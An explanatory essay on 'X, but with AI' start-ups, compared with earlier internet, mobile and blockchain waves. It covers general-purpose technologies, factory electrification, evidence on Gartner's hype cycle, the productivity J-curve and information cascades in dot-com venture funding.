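# Technology hype and the "X, but with AI" product, compared with the internet and mobile waves

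## What does "it's like X, but with AI" mean?

"X, but with AI" describes a new product as something people already use with artificial intelligence added, such as a tutor, but with AI, or a travel agent, but with AI. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, gave the formula its best-known wording in an October 2014 *Wired* article, where he predicted that the next 10,000 start-ups would follow one plan: "Take X and add AI" (discussed in Wladawsky-Berger, 2014). He expected AI to become a utility like electricity, cheap and rather boring, which people would buy in whatever quantity they needed. He repeated the forecast in a TED talk, telling the audience that they could already buy AI from Google at six cents for 100 requests (insideHPC, *How AI can bring on a second Industrial Revolution*, 2017).

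Founders had made similar pitches before. In the late 1990s they proposed X on the internet, such as groceries, pet food or books ordered from a website. Apple advertised the iPhone in 2009 with the slogan "There's an app for that". A few years later, "Uber for X" meant a service that customers could order on their phones, as they order a car from Uber. Around 2017 many founders pitched X on the blockchain, a shared ledger with identical copies on many computers.

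What happened to those products is probably the best available evidence of what will happen to the AI ones. It is good evidence only to the extent that the technologies are alike, and economists have a concept for the similarity that matters most.

### General-purpose technologies

A general-purpose technology spreads to most sectors, keeps improving and so keeps lowering its users' costs, and prompts further inventions. Jovanovic and Rousseau list these three properties, restating a definition that goes back to a 1995 article by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg called the third property "innovational complementarities", meaning that when the technology improves, research and development in the industries that use it becomes more productive too. Cheaper computer chips, for example, made it worthwhile to design products around chips.

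David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, quote a remark from the 1995 article that most such technologies open up opportunities and do not offer "complete, final solutions". This bears directly on start-ups, because someone still has to work out what to do with the technologies.

Electricity and the internet fit the definition easily, and AI seems to as well. Blockchain fits much less well, since cryptocurrency is still its main use. Mobile is harder to place. David and Wright worried that economists' lists of general-purpose technologies had grown too long, and suggested that some entries were branches of a deeper one. The smartphone may be a branch of computing and the internet. Ristuccia and Solomou go further and question whether the concept is useful at all. They object to the claim that such a technology must raise productivity growth for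 a long period, using electricity, the standard example, as their test case. Their objection concerns national growth statistics, so it matters less for how founders and customers take up a new technology.

### What happened when factories added electricity

Kelly liked to compare AI with electricity, and the history of electricity includes a very literal case of "take X and add", which the economic historian Paul David described in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer". Edison's light bulb dates from 1879 and his first central generating stations from about 1881. Yet in 1900, according to David's figures as cited in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Factories didn't get half their power from electricity until about 1919, and the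 share reached nearly 80% by 1929.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. The building was designed around the engine, with several floors stacked close to it and walls strong enough to brace the shafts. Factories that went electric often began by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor and keeping everything else, which did little for productivity, according to History News Network. Many later adopted "group drive", in which each of several motors turned a shorter shaft for a cluster of related machines. Owners could do without the shafts only when they adopted "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor.

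The large gains came from that last step. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, which David drew on, found that the saving in energy mattered less than the extra output from the same labor and capital. Without overhead shafts, a factory could occupy one lightly built story. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials stopped traveling back and forth, and could rebuild one department without halting the rest. David and Wright report that manufacturing output relative to labor and capital grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Electricity was not the only cause. Wages rose sharply once mass immigration from Europe ended, and David and Wright argue that employers' new ways of hiring and keeping workers contributed to the surge.

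David argued that owners waited because replacing a steam plant that still worked did not pay. Suppose, using invented figures, that an old plant is already paid for and costs $100 a year to run, while an electric plant would cost $70 a year to run and $40 a year to finance. Switching would raise the owner's yearly cost from $100 to $110, so it makes sense to keep the steam engine. A newcomer must finance a plant either way. If a steam plant also costs $40 a year to finance, the newcomer would pay $140 a year for steam or $110 for electricity, and so chooses electricity. Damron, in *Gains from factory electrification*, found this pattern in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, where established manufacturers' earlier investments kept them from taking full advantage of electric power.

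Not everyone accepts the story of a long delay. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Martin Fiszbein and colleagues used county-level data on American industries from 1890 to 1940 to compare places nearer to and farther from early hydroelectric plants. They found that electricity raised output per worker quickly and lastingly. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Fiszbein and colleagues measured what happened once power arrived, whereas much of David's delay consists of factories that had not yet switched. They still disagree about how long electrified factories needed to learn to use the new power. But Fiszbein and colleagues also found that organizational changes came soon after electrification and may have contributed to the gains, so their result doesn't show that motors alone were enough. David himself stressed in *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of his argument, that such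 transitions depend on circumstances, so electricity's forty-year delay is not a forecast for AI.

Kelly's own example, in a talk reported in AdNews' *Cannes*, was the water pump, which went from hand pump to electric pump to "smart pump". The example is fair, but a pump is one machine with one job, so adding a motor improves it immediately. A factory is a system in which every part had adapted to steam. Most products that businesses buy are somewhere between the two.

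### Three kinds of product under one description

"X, but with" can describe an old product made more cheaply, an old product with a feature added, or a native product, meaning one that could not have existed before the technology.

| | Internet | Mobile | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old product, done more cheaply | Buying shares on a website instead of through a broker on the phone | Depositing a check by photographing it | Machine translation of a product manual |
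| Old product, feature added | A newspaper with a searchable archive | An airline ticket with the boarding pass on the phone | A note-taking program that summarizes the notes |
| Native product | A web search engine | Ride-hailing, which relies on the live location of driver and passenger | A chatbot that converses on almost any subject |

These kinds of product face different risks. A company that sells the old product more cheaply depends on its costs staying low. A company that adds a feature competes with the established seller of X, who already has the customers and can add the same feature. A native product has no established competitor at first, but nobody has shown that people want it.

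Whether a product is "X, but with AI" or something new is a matter of judgment. An AI system that writes software from a plain-language request is a cheaper programmer to a company that already employs programmers, but closer to something new for a shopkeeper who could never have hired one. Investors also use the word "native" loosely. *Big Ideas 2026*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applies "AI native" to manufacturing companies that start from simulation and automated design. Here the term describes how a company works, and its factories may still make traditional goods.

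"Uber for X" is an odd case because Uber was itself a native product. Founders took something that smartphones had made possible for car rides and assumed it would work for laundry or dog-walking.

### Why the formula appeals

In 2008, the start-up advice site Venture Hacks recommended the "high concept pitch" in *For investors, the product is nothing*. The idea comes from Hollywood, where "Jaws in space" could stand for *Alien*. The article's start-up examples include "Friendster for dogs" for the pet site Dogster and "Flickr for video" for YouTube. A good high concept pitch is one short sentence made of things the listener already knows. Much of its value comes from being easy to repeat, since an investor can pass it on to partners, a customer to friends, and a journalist to readers.

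It also uses demand for an existing product as evidence of demand for the new one. Plenty of people were sharing photographs on Flickr, so sharing videos sounded plausible. An investor who hears "accounting software, but with AI" doesn't have to wonder whether businesses want accounting software. The remaining doubt seems to be whether the AI works, and a demonstration can settle that in minutes. This is an advantage over proposing something no one has ever bought. But demand for the existing product doesn't always last. Friendster, the social network in Dogster's pitch, lost out to MySpace and Facebook.

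Jason Cohen (2009), in *High-concept pitches are not your friend*, objected that such a short description omits too much and presents the company as a copy of something else. He imagined selling a pocket-sized projector as "iPhone for projectors". The phrase suggests something small and attractive, but it might also have reminded a traveling salesperson in 2009 of the iPhone's reputation for working badly with Microsoft Office. In a later post, Venture Hacks agreed that such pitches are too simple and called them "the beginning of a conversation, not the end of one".

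### What the formula omits

A founder still has to explain costs first. Software companies can be so profitable largely because an extra user of ordinary software costs them almost nothing, but an AI product uses computing power for every request. The venture capital firm Foundation Capital suggested in *Ten predictions for tech and AI in 2025* that a chatbot that is right 90% of the time might cost $10 per user, and that one right 99.9% of the time could justify $1,000. These are an investor's round numbers, not measurements, but they illustrate why a cheap demonstration is a poor guide to the cost of a product that customers can rely on.

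If 10,000 start-ups can follow the same plan, the plan gives none of them an advantage over the others. Kelly's six-cent price was also open to every competitor, just as no shop today gains an edge from having electric light. A reader similarly commented under the Venture Hacks article that every video-sharing site could have called itself "Flickr for video". AI start-ups also compete with the model providers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build large AI models and sell access to them. In *What will startups do in 2030?*, Benn Stancil asks what products will be left to build once a general model can gather its own context and use its own tools.

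Perhaps the most serious omission from the formula is that X already meets the demand it relies on. X's customers have data in it, staff who know it, and often a contract. Like the owner of the steam plant, they compare the full cost of the new product with only the running cost of the old one. The new product has to become enough better than X to justify the cost of switching, and it has to do so before the seller of X improves X.

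### Four meanings of failure

Forecasts about AI start-ups often run together failures of different things.

A product fails when its maker stops offering it, but the company can survive. Tiny Speck closed its online game, *Glitch*, in 2012 and turned its in-house chat tool into Slack. A company fails when it closes, but not necessarily when it loses its independence. Google bought YouTube in 2006 and kept the site running. An investment fails when the backers earn less than they expected, which can happen even with a healthy company if they paid too much for their shares.

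A technology fails when it does not do what people hoped and they largely give up on it. This has already happened to artificial intelligence. Wladawsky-Berger recalls that many early researchers expected human-level machines within a generation, and that interest and funding collapsed after years of unfulfilled promises. The field recovered when researchers stopped trying to program intelligence directly and turned to statistical methods and large amounts of data. So even this kind of failure may be temporary, or may apply only to one approach.

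David's *Productivity growth prospects and the new economy in historical perspective* describes how, in the autumn of 2000, *The Industry Standard*, a leading trade magazine of the internet business, was asking experts whether reports of the death of the dot-coms were exaggerated. Many dot-coms did fail, and the magazine closed the following year, but internet use kept growing throughout.

The evidence on the three waves measures different items on this list. The main study of dot-com survival follows firms and counts acquired firms as survivors. Share prices show how investors fared. The hype cycle, a curve drawn by the consultancy Gartner, tracks expectations of a technology. Closure counts cover only firms, so they miss products that surviving companies dropped. For example, Kellblog, a blog on the software business, reports 769 American start-up shutdowns in 2023 and 966 in 2024. These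 counts also don't include the number of start-ups operating at the time, so they don't give an exit rate, the share of firms operating at the start of a year that exit during it.

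## Do new technologies really pass through a hype cycle?

*The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole hype cycle. Academic studies have found plenty of hype but little support for Gartner's curve. Even so, backers of an unpopular technology often cite the curve as a reason to expect a comeback.

### The curve, phase by phase

Gartner's chart plots a single line over time that rises steeply, drops steeply and then climbs gently to a level stretch. Gartner divides it into five phases. A technology starts at the Innovation Trigger, when a breakthrough gets press attention, often before there is a usable product to buy. Publicity grows until the Peak of Inflated Expectations, where there are some success stories and many failures. In the Trough of Disillusionment, trials disappoint, interest wanes, and some of the companies selling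 the technology close. On the Slope of Enlightenment, the remaining companies bring out better versions, and more customers learn what the technology is good for. Mainstream adoption takes off on the Plateau of Productivity.

*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) added figures for Gartner's clients. The first products are expensive and awkward. Bluetooth headsets, for example, sold for $200 in 2002, although Linden and Fenn expected the chip inside to end up costing about $5. Almost no one has adopted the technology at the peak. Adoption is often well under 5% of potential customers when the slope begins, and about 30% when the plateau begins. An ordinary technology takes five to eight years to reach the plateau, a fast one takes two to four, and a slow one, such as email or the internet, takes a decade or two.

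Linden and Fenn also expected many sellers to fail or merge in the trough, even when the technology later succeeds. So a founder who trusts the curve still cannot be sure their company will survive until the recovery.

### What the vertical axis measures

Linden and Fenn labeled the vertical axis "visibility". Gartner's more recent charts label it "expectations". Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, criticize this inconsistency because visibility and expectations are different. A researcher can measure visibility by counting articles. Expectations are beliefs about the future, and engineers may have high hopes for a technology the press ignores.

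Gartner's analysts agree on a technology's position in the cycle by discussion rather than calculating it. Linden and Fenn explain that the analysts rely mainly on the amount of hype early in the cycle, and mainly on maturity and adoption later. This makes the final climb less impressive than it looks, because if the line follows publicity on the left and use on the right, it will turn upward for any technology that people end up using, even if the excitement never returns.

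### Where the curve came from

Howard Fosdick, a computing consultant, published the original idea in a trade magazine in September 1992. *The Sociology of Technology Adoption* (Fosdick, 1992) drew two lines, one for a technology's usefulness to companies' computing departments and one for its publicity. The publicity line peaks first and falls as the technology becomes useful. His best example was DB2, IBM's database software. IBM announced it in 1983 and released it in 1985, but by Fosdick's account it became usable only in 1987. DB2 dominated its market by 1990, but it had received the most press attention between 1983 and 1985.

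Fosdick attributed the gap to people's incentives. Magazines need headlines, vendors need to use the fashionable words, and conference organizers paid him more to talk about trends than about mature products. He cautioned that his usability curve described a technology "that succeeds" and that he could not verify the figure quantitatively.

The Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn introduced the hype cycle as a single curve in 1995. In 2003 Linden and Fenn wrote that most technologies would "inevitably progress through" overenthusiasm and disillusionment, but their report also lists many exceptions. Text messaging skipped the peak and the trough. "Ghost" technologies stay in the trough for years, "phoenix" technologies repeat the cycle (artificial intelligence was one of their examples), and others die before reaching the plateau. It's hard to think of a history that would count against a scheme with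 so many exceptions, so the useful tests count how often each path occurs.

### Tests of the curve

*The Economist* attempted such a count in an August 2024 article, "Artificial intelligence is losing hype". It traced breakthrough technologies over time and found that perhaps a fifth went from innovation to excitement to despondency to wide use. Many others became widely used without these swings. Of the technologies that fell into the trough, six in ten did not recover.

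If both figures describe the same set of technologies, then 20 out of every 100 complete the cycle. Those 20 are the four in ten that climb out of the trough, so about 50 must have fallen into it, and 30 stayed there. The other 50 never had a trough. These estimates are rough, and I would guess that they overstate how often technologies follow the curve, because a list of breakthroughs is likely to leave out forgotten failures.

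*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), by Michael Mullany, an investor at Icon Ventures, reviews Gartner's annual charts of emerging technologies, mainly those from 2000 onward. His firm said Gartner's predictions had held up "Not that well". Of the more than 200 technologies on the charts, only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, appeared early and then moved along the curve in roughly the expected order. More than 50 appeared in a single year and never again.

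Mullany's review mostly tests how well Gartner's analysts placed technologies on the curve. They could have overlooked or misplaced a technology that did have a peak and a trough, and a technology that disappeared from the charts may have continued under another name. Still, the curve is not much use for forecasting if the people who know it best can't place technologies on it.

Academic researchers have compared the charts with other data. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, studied Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. In a small test, they checked three of these (tidal power, solar panels and a method of generating electricity from gasified coal) against counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticized Gartner's approach and urged the company to adopt a mathematical model.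 Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and reported "incongruences" with what Gartner had published. They proposed looking for peaks and disappointments within ordinary models of how products spread, without assuming that the full cycle exists.

van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity. The patterns varied a lot, and some fields coped with disappointment better than others.

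Other evidence supports the hype cycle. Shi and Herniman describe a study by Alkemade and Suurs, who analyzed several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of a hype cycle in all three fuels they examined. Some dot-com technologies also behaved as Gartner would predict. *2002 Emerging Technologies Hype Cycle* (Fenn, 2002) placed an unusually large number of technologies from the late-1990s boom in the trough, while internet telephony was at last climbing out and wireless local networks were reaching the plateau. Hype followed by disappointment is therefore fairly common, but the evidence that technologies follow a standard curve is much weaker, and the evidence that they recover is the weakest.

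### The survivorship error

People remember the technologies that succeeded, and every widely used technology that once had a trough has by definition recovered from it. Anyone who studies only today's successes will find a recovery rate of 100%, whereas *The Economist* estimates the rate at 40%. Fosdick's restriction to technologies that succeed was therefore essential, because without it the chart implies that every technology will recover.

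The cryptocurrency critic David Gerard objects to how blockchain advocates use this promise of recovery. When Bitcoin disappoints, they reply that the internet also had its slump and that the slope must come next. Gerard points out that during the trough, supporters lack evidence that their technology will recover. Gartner accepts that some technologies don't. Its charts label those that will become obsolete before the plateau, and a Gartner speaker said in a talk about AI that sometimes a technology enters the trough and "never comes out".

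It is also a mistake to treat a trough as proof of failure. In 2003 Linden and Fenn listed video on demand among their ghosts, a few years before Netflix began streaming films. Fosdick gave computing managers more useful advice, which was to ignore the publicity and ask vendors for customers who had used the technology successfully.

### Gartner's case for the curve

Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022) quotes Fenn as saying that the curve "was really an observation", but Gartner sells it as a guide to timing. According to a Gartner summary, it is meant to help clients avoid adopting a technology too early, giving up too soon or adopting too late. A company that can tolerate failed experiments might buy at the peak, and a cautious one might wait for others to show results.

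This is reasonable advice for buyers, and it holds even if some technologies never recover. But a client can only time a purchase if the analysts have placed the technology correctly. Gartner also forecasts how many years each technology needs to reach the plateau, and Mullany's review is relevant to those forecasts. Timing advice is less useful to a start-up than to its customers, who can easily wait out the trough while the start-up still has to pay its staff.

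### Perez: a slump caused by finance

Carlota Perez, a scholar of technology and economic development, offered a different account of boom, slump and growth in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s, from mechanized cotton mills to computers and telecommunications, which she dates from 1971. Each takes roughly half a century to spread and has two main periods.

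In the installation period, financiers pour money into new firms and infrastructure. Share prices stop reflecting profits and eventually crash. During the turning point that follows, governments and businesses work out new rules. In the deployment period, the technology spreads through the rest of the economy, and companies that make things, rather than financiers, decide where the money goes. These companies often build on what investors funded during the bubble. Many investors in British railways lost heavily in the late 1840s, but the track remained in use.

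This explains how a crash can ruin investors and also help later users, which Gartner's curve leaves out. In Perez's account, the recovery isn't automatic, because it depends on political choices. Her evidence is thin, since she has only five cases and chose them in hindsight, so a would-be revolution that stalled after its bubble would not be on the list. Her dates are also flexible, as she later treated the crashes of 2000 and 2008 as parts of one turning point. In a 2024 essay she counted AI as part of the computing revolution rather than a new one. If that is right, her periods don't clearly predict a crash for AI, because the computing revolution's installation bubble has already happened.

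### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), explained how productivity can appear to fall while a general-purpose technology is spreading successfully. To benefit from such a technology, a firm has to redesign its work and train its staff, much as factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors. Statisticians count the hours employees spend on this but mostly don't count what those hours produce, because nobody sells it.

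In a made-up example, a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. In years 2 and 3, it takes ten of them off production to redesign its methods. From year 4, all 100 are back in production and each makes 1.1 units a year.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning | Goods made | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
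| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 110 | 1.10 | 1.04 |

The last column values the redesign at the goods those ten workers would otherwise have made, which adds 10 units in each of years 2 and 3, or 20 in total. If financing and updating the new methods takes 30% of that total each year, the firm uses up 6 units in year 4, and productivity is (110 − 6) / 100 = 1.04. Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 22%. With the redesign counted, it never falls and rises by 4%. The official figures therefore understate productivity during the investment and overstate its growth afterwards.

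Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US productivity, meaning output relative to labor and capital, was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed, once they counted the hidden investment that went with computers and software. They inferred the size of that investment from share prices. If investors value a firm's computers at far more than they cost, the firm has presumably built something useful around them. In a bubble, however, this method would wrongly count investors' enthusiasm as investment.

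This dip can happen while everyone is optimistic and adoption is rising. But a firm that wastes its redesign effort has the same figures in years 2 and 3 as one that succeeds, so the J-curve, like the hype cycle, can be used to excuse poor results. Its advantage is that observers can check whether firms are actually reorganizing. The dip may also be brief, since electrified American counties gained output per worker quickly, as the previous section described.

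### Where AI stood in 2025 and 2026

Generative AI first appeared on Gartner's emerging-technologies chart in 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). Gartner (2024) placed it just past the peak in August 2024, and by 2025 it was in the trough. In January 2026, Gartner analyst John-David Lovelock said that AI would stay there throughout the year (Gartner, 2026).

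AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, were at the peak in August 2025, according to Gartner (2025). Agentic AI was still at the peak in Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*. Most current agents are generative models with access to tools. Gartner has long allowed different uses of one technology to have different positions on the cycle, which is sensible, but it means that the same product can be in the trough or at the peak depending on whether its founder calls it generative AI or an agent.

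In the January release that put AI in the trough, Gartner still forecast that worldwide AI spending would rise 44% in 2026, to $2.52 trillion. In May Gartner (2026) raised the forecast to 47% growth, or $2.59 trillion. Infrastructure such as chips and servers accounts for over 45% of that total, and technology vendors drive most of the infrastructure spending, so the total partly reflects sellers' confidence. Software spending is closer to what customers choose to buy, and CIO Dive reports a forecast that it will grow nearly 60%, to $452 billion. A later section covers what AI companies have actually earned.

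Figures on use are more mixed. In a survey that Gartner (2026) cited in October, only 17% of organizations had deployed AI agents, but more than 60% expected to within two years. Gartner also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. In another Gartner survey, 22% of organizations had successfully scaled AI across several business units or put AI first in how they work. The average company spent about $1.9 million on generative AI in 2024, but fewer than 30% of the people leading AI projects thought their chief executive was happy with the results, according to BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025).

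So opinion fell while spending rose. Gartner defines the trough as a period when interest wanes and investment continues only if the surviving sellers satisfy their early customers. That poorly describes a market growing by almost half in a year. The J-curve fits better because it predicts heavy spending with little benefit at first. But the same pattern would appear if much of the money were being wasted, and we can't yet tell from the 2026 figures which is happening.

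Lovelock expects that while AI is in the trough, businesses will get it mostly from the software companies they already buy from, and seldom through ambitious new projects. If he is right, a start-up selling "X, but with AI" would face customers who are spending freely on AI but buying it from the maker of X.

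## Why do so many founders and investors make the same bet at once?

Gartner's curve describes excitement about a technology but doesn't explain why so many people put money into the same idea at once. They may get carried away, or each may reason sensibly from what the others have done, which can still lead the whole group into a bad bet.

### How a belief cascade starts

In a belief cascade, each person copies earlier decisions and ignores their own information. Economists introduced the idea, usually called an "information cascade", in 1992, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research since then. The standard example, which applies equally well to investors, has students guess the contents of an urn. *An Information Cascade* (The Noisy Channel, 2010) describes this example, taken from a textbook by David Easley and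 Jon Kleinberg.

Suppose investors take turns deciding whether to back online grocery stores, which are equally likely to be a good or a bad bet. Each investor's private research points to the right answer two times in three. Investors can see what earlier ones decided but not what their research found.

The first investor has only her own research to go on, so she invests if it is favorable. The second investor sees her invest and can infer what she found. If his own research is also favorable, he invests. If it is unfavorable, the two findings cancel out, and we can assume that he trusts his own and stays out. So when the first two both invest, everyone knows that both had favorable findings.

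Now the third investor's research comes back unfavorable. If online groceries are a good bet, the chance of two favorable findings followed by an unfavorable one is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27. If they are a bad bet, it is 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27. The first is twice as likely as the second, so the chance that the bet is good is 2/3, and she should invest despite her own research. She would have invested whatever she found, so the fourth investor learns nothing from her decision and is in the same position she was, as is every investor after that.

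The first two findings are both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9. Otherwise they disagree, and the third investor is in the same position as the first. A right cascade is four times as likely as a wrong one, so the group ends up wrong one time in five. (If undecided investors toss a coin instead, the formula in Bikhchandani and colleagues gives two times in seven.) An investor working alone would be wrong one time in three, so copying helps a little. But if 25 investors pooled their research and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 4% of the time. In this example, a hundred backers of online groceries provide only as much evidence as two independent opinions, even though they look like a hundred.

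A cascade is also fragile, because everyone in it knows how little information supports it. One piece of bad news, no more reliable than one investor's research, is enough for the next investor's own findings to affect her decision again. Reputation makes cascades start sooner. If people believe the first investor's judgment is even slightly better than theirs, the second investor copies her immediately, and the whole group then relies on one person's research.

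*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested a version of the urn game and found that cascades formed in most of the rounds in which they could. In a field experiment at the Chicago Board of Trade, professional traders also followed other people's mistakes against their own information. The simple model depends on investors having only a few options. If an investor with doubts put in a little less money, later investors could infer the doubt from the amount. Venture capitalists can choose how much to invest, so a cascade among them should hide less of their private information than the one in the example.

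### The belief in Get Big Fast

Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006) argue in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* that a cascade formed among venture capitalists in the late 1990s. The belief they shared was more about how to run an internet company than whether the internet would matter. The strategy, known as Get Big Fast, was to spend heavily to win customers before rivals did and leave profit for later. Its supporters relied on "first-mover advantage", the idea that the first company to grow large in a market can keep later ones out.

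The strategy suits some businesses. *A Strategy's Limitations*, an excerpt from *Buy, Lie, and Sell High*, summarizes the conditions identified by Thomas Eisenmann of Harvard Business School. They include large up-front investments and customers who prefer the provider that everyone else uses, as computer owners did with Microsoft's operating system. Online retail did not meet the second condition well, since few people care where others buy pet food.

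Business magazines mostly left out such qualifications, which had appeared in economics journals. Goldfarb and colleagues cite a study by Lisa Bolton and Chip Heath, who found that the business press treated first-mover advantage far more favorably than the academic literature did, and that managers who followed the media more also believed more in the advantage. Amazon seemed to confirm the idea. According to *Like Sheep to the Slaughter*, another excerpt from *Buy, Lie, and Sell High*, Amazon's 18-month lead over established booksellers made investors and founders look for the same opening in every other product category. Goldfarb and Kirsch recount in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019) that the online toy store eToys was worth $7.7 billion at $86 a share, 35% more than Toys "R" Us. eToys had sales of $30 million in 1999, and Toys "R" Us could sell that much in a single day.

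For several years no one could show that the first-mover strategy was failing, because its followers expected to lose money at first. After the 1998 Christmas season, the press judged online stores by their sales and customer numbers and rarely mentioned profit. Belief in first-mover advantage also discouraged the experiments that might have discredited it, because founders who held it would stay out of a market that already had a large entrant. At Christmas 1999 online sales doubled or tripled, but this time people asked about profits, and few internet companies had any.

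### Why the money stopped

Funding collapsed when investors found out that Get Big Fast was a mistake, even though they could have moved their money to smaller, more careful companies. To explain this, Goldfarb and colleagues built a model with two groups, venture capitalists and the people whose money they invest.

Venture capitalists take turns considering one opportunity each. An opportunity may suit a large company, suit a small one, or not be worth backing. Each venture capitalist has unreliable private information about which it is, and makes a large bet, makes a small bet or buys safe bonds. A bet on a start-up pays only if its size suits the opportunity. Other venture capitalists see the type of bet immediately and later learn whether it worked. The investors see only whether the money went into a start-up or into bonds, and learn the results later still.

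The two groups also want different things. In the paper's worked example, which uses unrealistic returns to keep the sums simple, $1 in bonds earns a profit of $3, while $1 in a start-up earns a profit of $10 if it succeeds and is lost if it fails. The venture capitalist takes 2/9 of any profit and bears none of the losses, so he expects to earn more from the start-up than from bonds if its chance of success is above 30%. His investors would get $8.78 back after his share if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, but they could get $4 by buying bonds themselves. They want him to back the start-up only if its chance of success is above 4/8.78, or about 46%. If the chance is between 30% and 46%, he wants to make an investment that they would rather he avoided.

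The example then follows one possible run of events, in which the early information happens to be misleading:

| Period | Venture capitalists | Their investors |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Five in a row have information favoring large bets, and make them | See money going into start-ups and grow more confident |
| 6 | The cascade has begun, so this one bets large regardless of private information | Still confident |
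| 7–10 | Learn that the first four large bets failed, and switch to small bets | See the first three failures from period 8 onward |
| 11–13 | Have no money to invest | See a fourth failure in period 11 and withdraw |
| 14 | Make small bets again | See that the first small bet succeeded, and return |

The first failure in period 7 ends the large-bet cascade, because cascades are fragile. By period 10 the venture capitalists have formed a new cascade around small bets. The investors know that the venture capitalists have probably switched, but they can't check, because small and large bets look the same to them. They also know that a venture capitalist would keep betting at odds they would refuse. After enough failures, the investors prefer to withdraw their money, at a time when the venture capitalists are choosing well.

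This example shows that a complete halt can happen without anyone being foolish, but not that it had to. Goldfarb and colleagues proved that both cascades are possible, but they could show the investors' withdrawal and return only by simulating this one example. The least realistic assumption is probably that the investors are ignorant, since most of the money in venture capital funds comes from pension funds, university endowments and similar institutions, which have a good idea of what the funds are doing. Goldfarb and colleagues accept this, and say the description better fits people who buy shares when a start-up goes public. If those buyers disappear, venture capitalists lose their main way of selling their stakes and have much less reason to invest.

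### What happened to dot-com funding

Venture capitalists funded about 50 internet companies a quarter until mid-1998 and 490 in the first quarter of 2000. After inflation, the average internet deal almost quadrupled in size between early 1996 and the summer of 2000, then fell back to its old level by mid-2002. First investments in new companies followed a similar pattern, so a few giant later deals for successful companies don't explain the rise and fall. Deals outside high technology also grew and shrank, but much less.

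New commitments to internet-related venture funds fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001, a 53-fold drop. Initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies first sell shares to the public, peaked at 44 internet companies in the third quarter of 1999 and fell to zero in the last quarter of 2000. Investment came much closer to stopping than to shifting toward smaller bets. Ten venture-backed internet companies went public in the last quarter of 2004, but at the time it seemed too early to call this a revival.

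The timing fits the model less well. Under the model, venture capitalists should have turned to smaller deals before share prices collapsed. The NASDAQ, the stock index that contained most internet companies, peaked in March 2000, but deals that summer were still almost four times their 1996 size. Venture funds raised another $16.5 billion in the second and third quarters of 2000. Either venture capitalists learned no sooner than everyone else, or those who had learned kept making large bets.

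Get Big Fast seems to have been a bad bet for investors. Goldfarb and colleagues looked at 138 internet companies that had each raised at least $3 million. Sixty-nine had closed and 17 had been sold or gone public, and the annual return on those 86 together was −44.5%. If the 52 still operating did as well as the 17, the return on the whole group would be 11.1%, which Goldfarb and colleagues considered optimistic. (Dot-coms in general did not close unusually fast, as a later section explains.) Early investors did better. Robert Hendershott found that $1 of venture capital put into dot-coms between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001, but almost all the gain came from a handful of companies funded by 1997.

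One surprising argument about the dot-com boom is that it produced too few internet companies. Webvan spent about $1 billion on delivering groceries in many cities at once. On this view, the same money could have paid for many small grocers trying different methods. strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble* gives the example of FreshDirect, which patiently refined its grocery business from a single site in Queens, New York. The argument is hard to test because no one can count the companies that founders decided not to start.

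### Did investors have to be foolish?

The economists Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi questioned whether investors had been irrational, arguing that high NASDAQ prices reflected great uncertainty about which businesses would work. Uncertainty about growth can make a company worth more because growth compounds. Suppose a company earns $1 million a year. If its profit is certain to grow 20% a year, it will earn $6.2 million a year after ten years. If growth is equally likely to be zero or 40%, it will earn either $1 million or $28.9 million, an average of about $15 million. An investor could sensibly pay more in the second case. When the uncertainty ends, most such companies turn out to be ordinary and their prices fall, although no one made a mistake.

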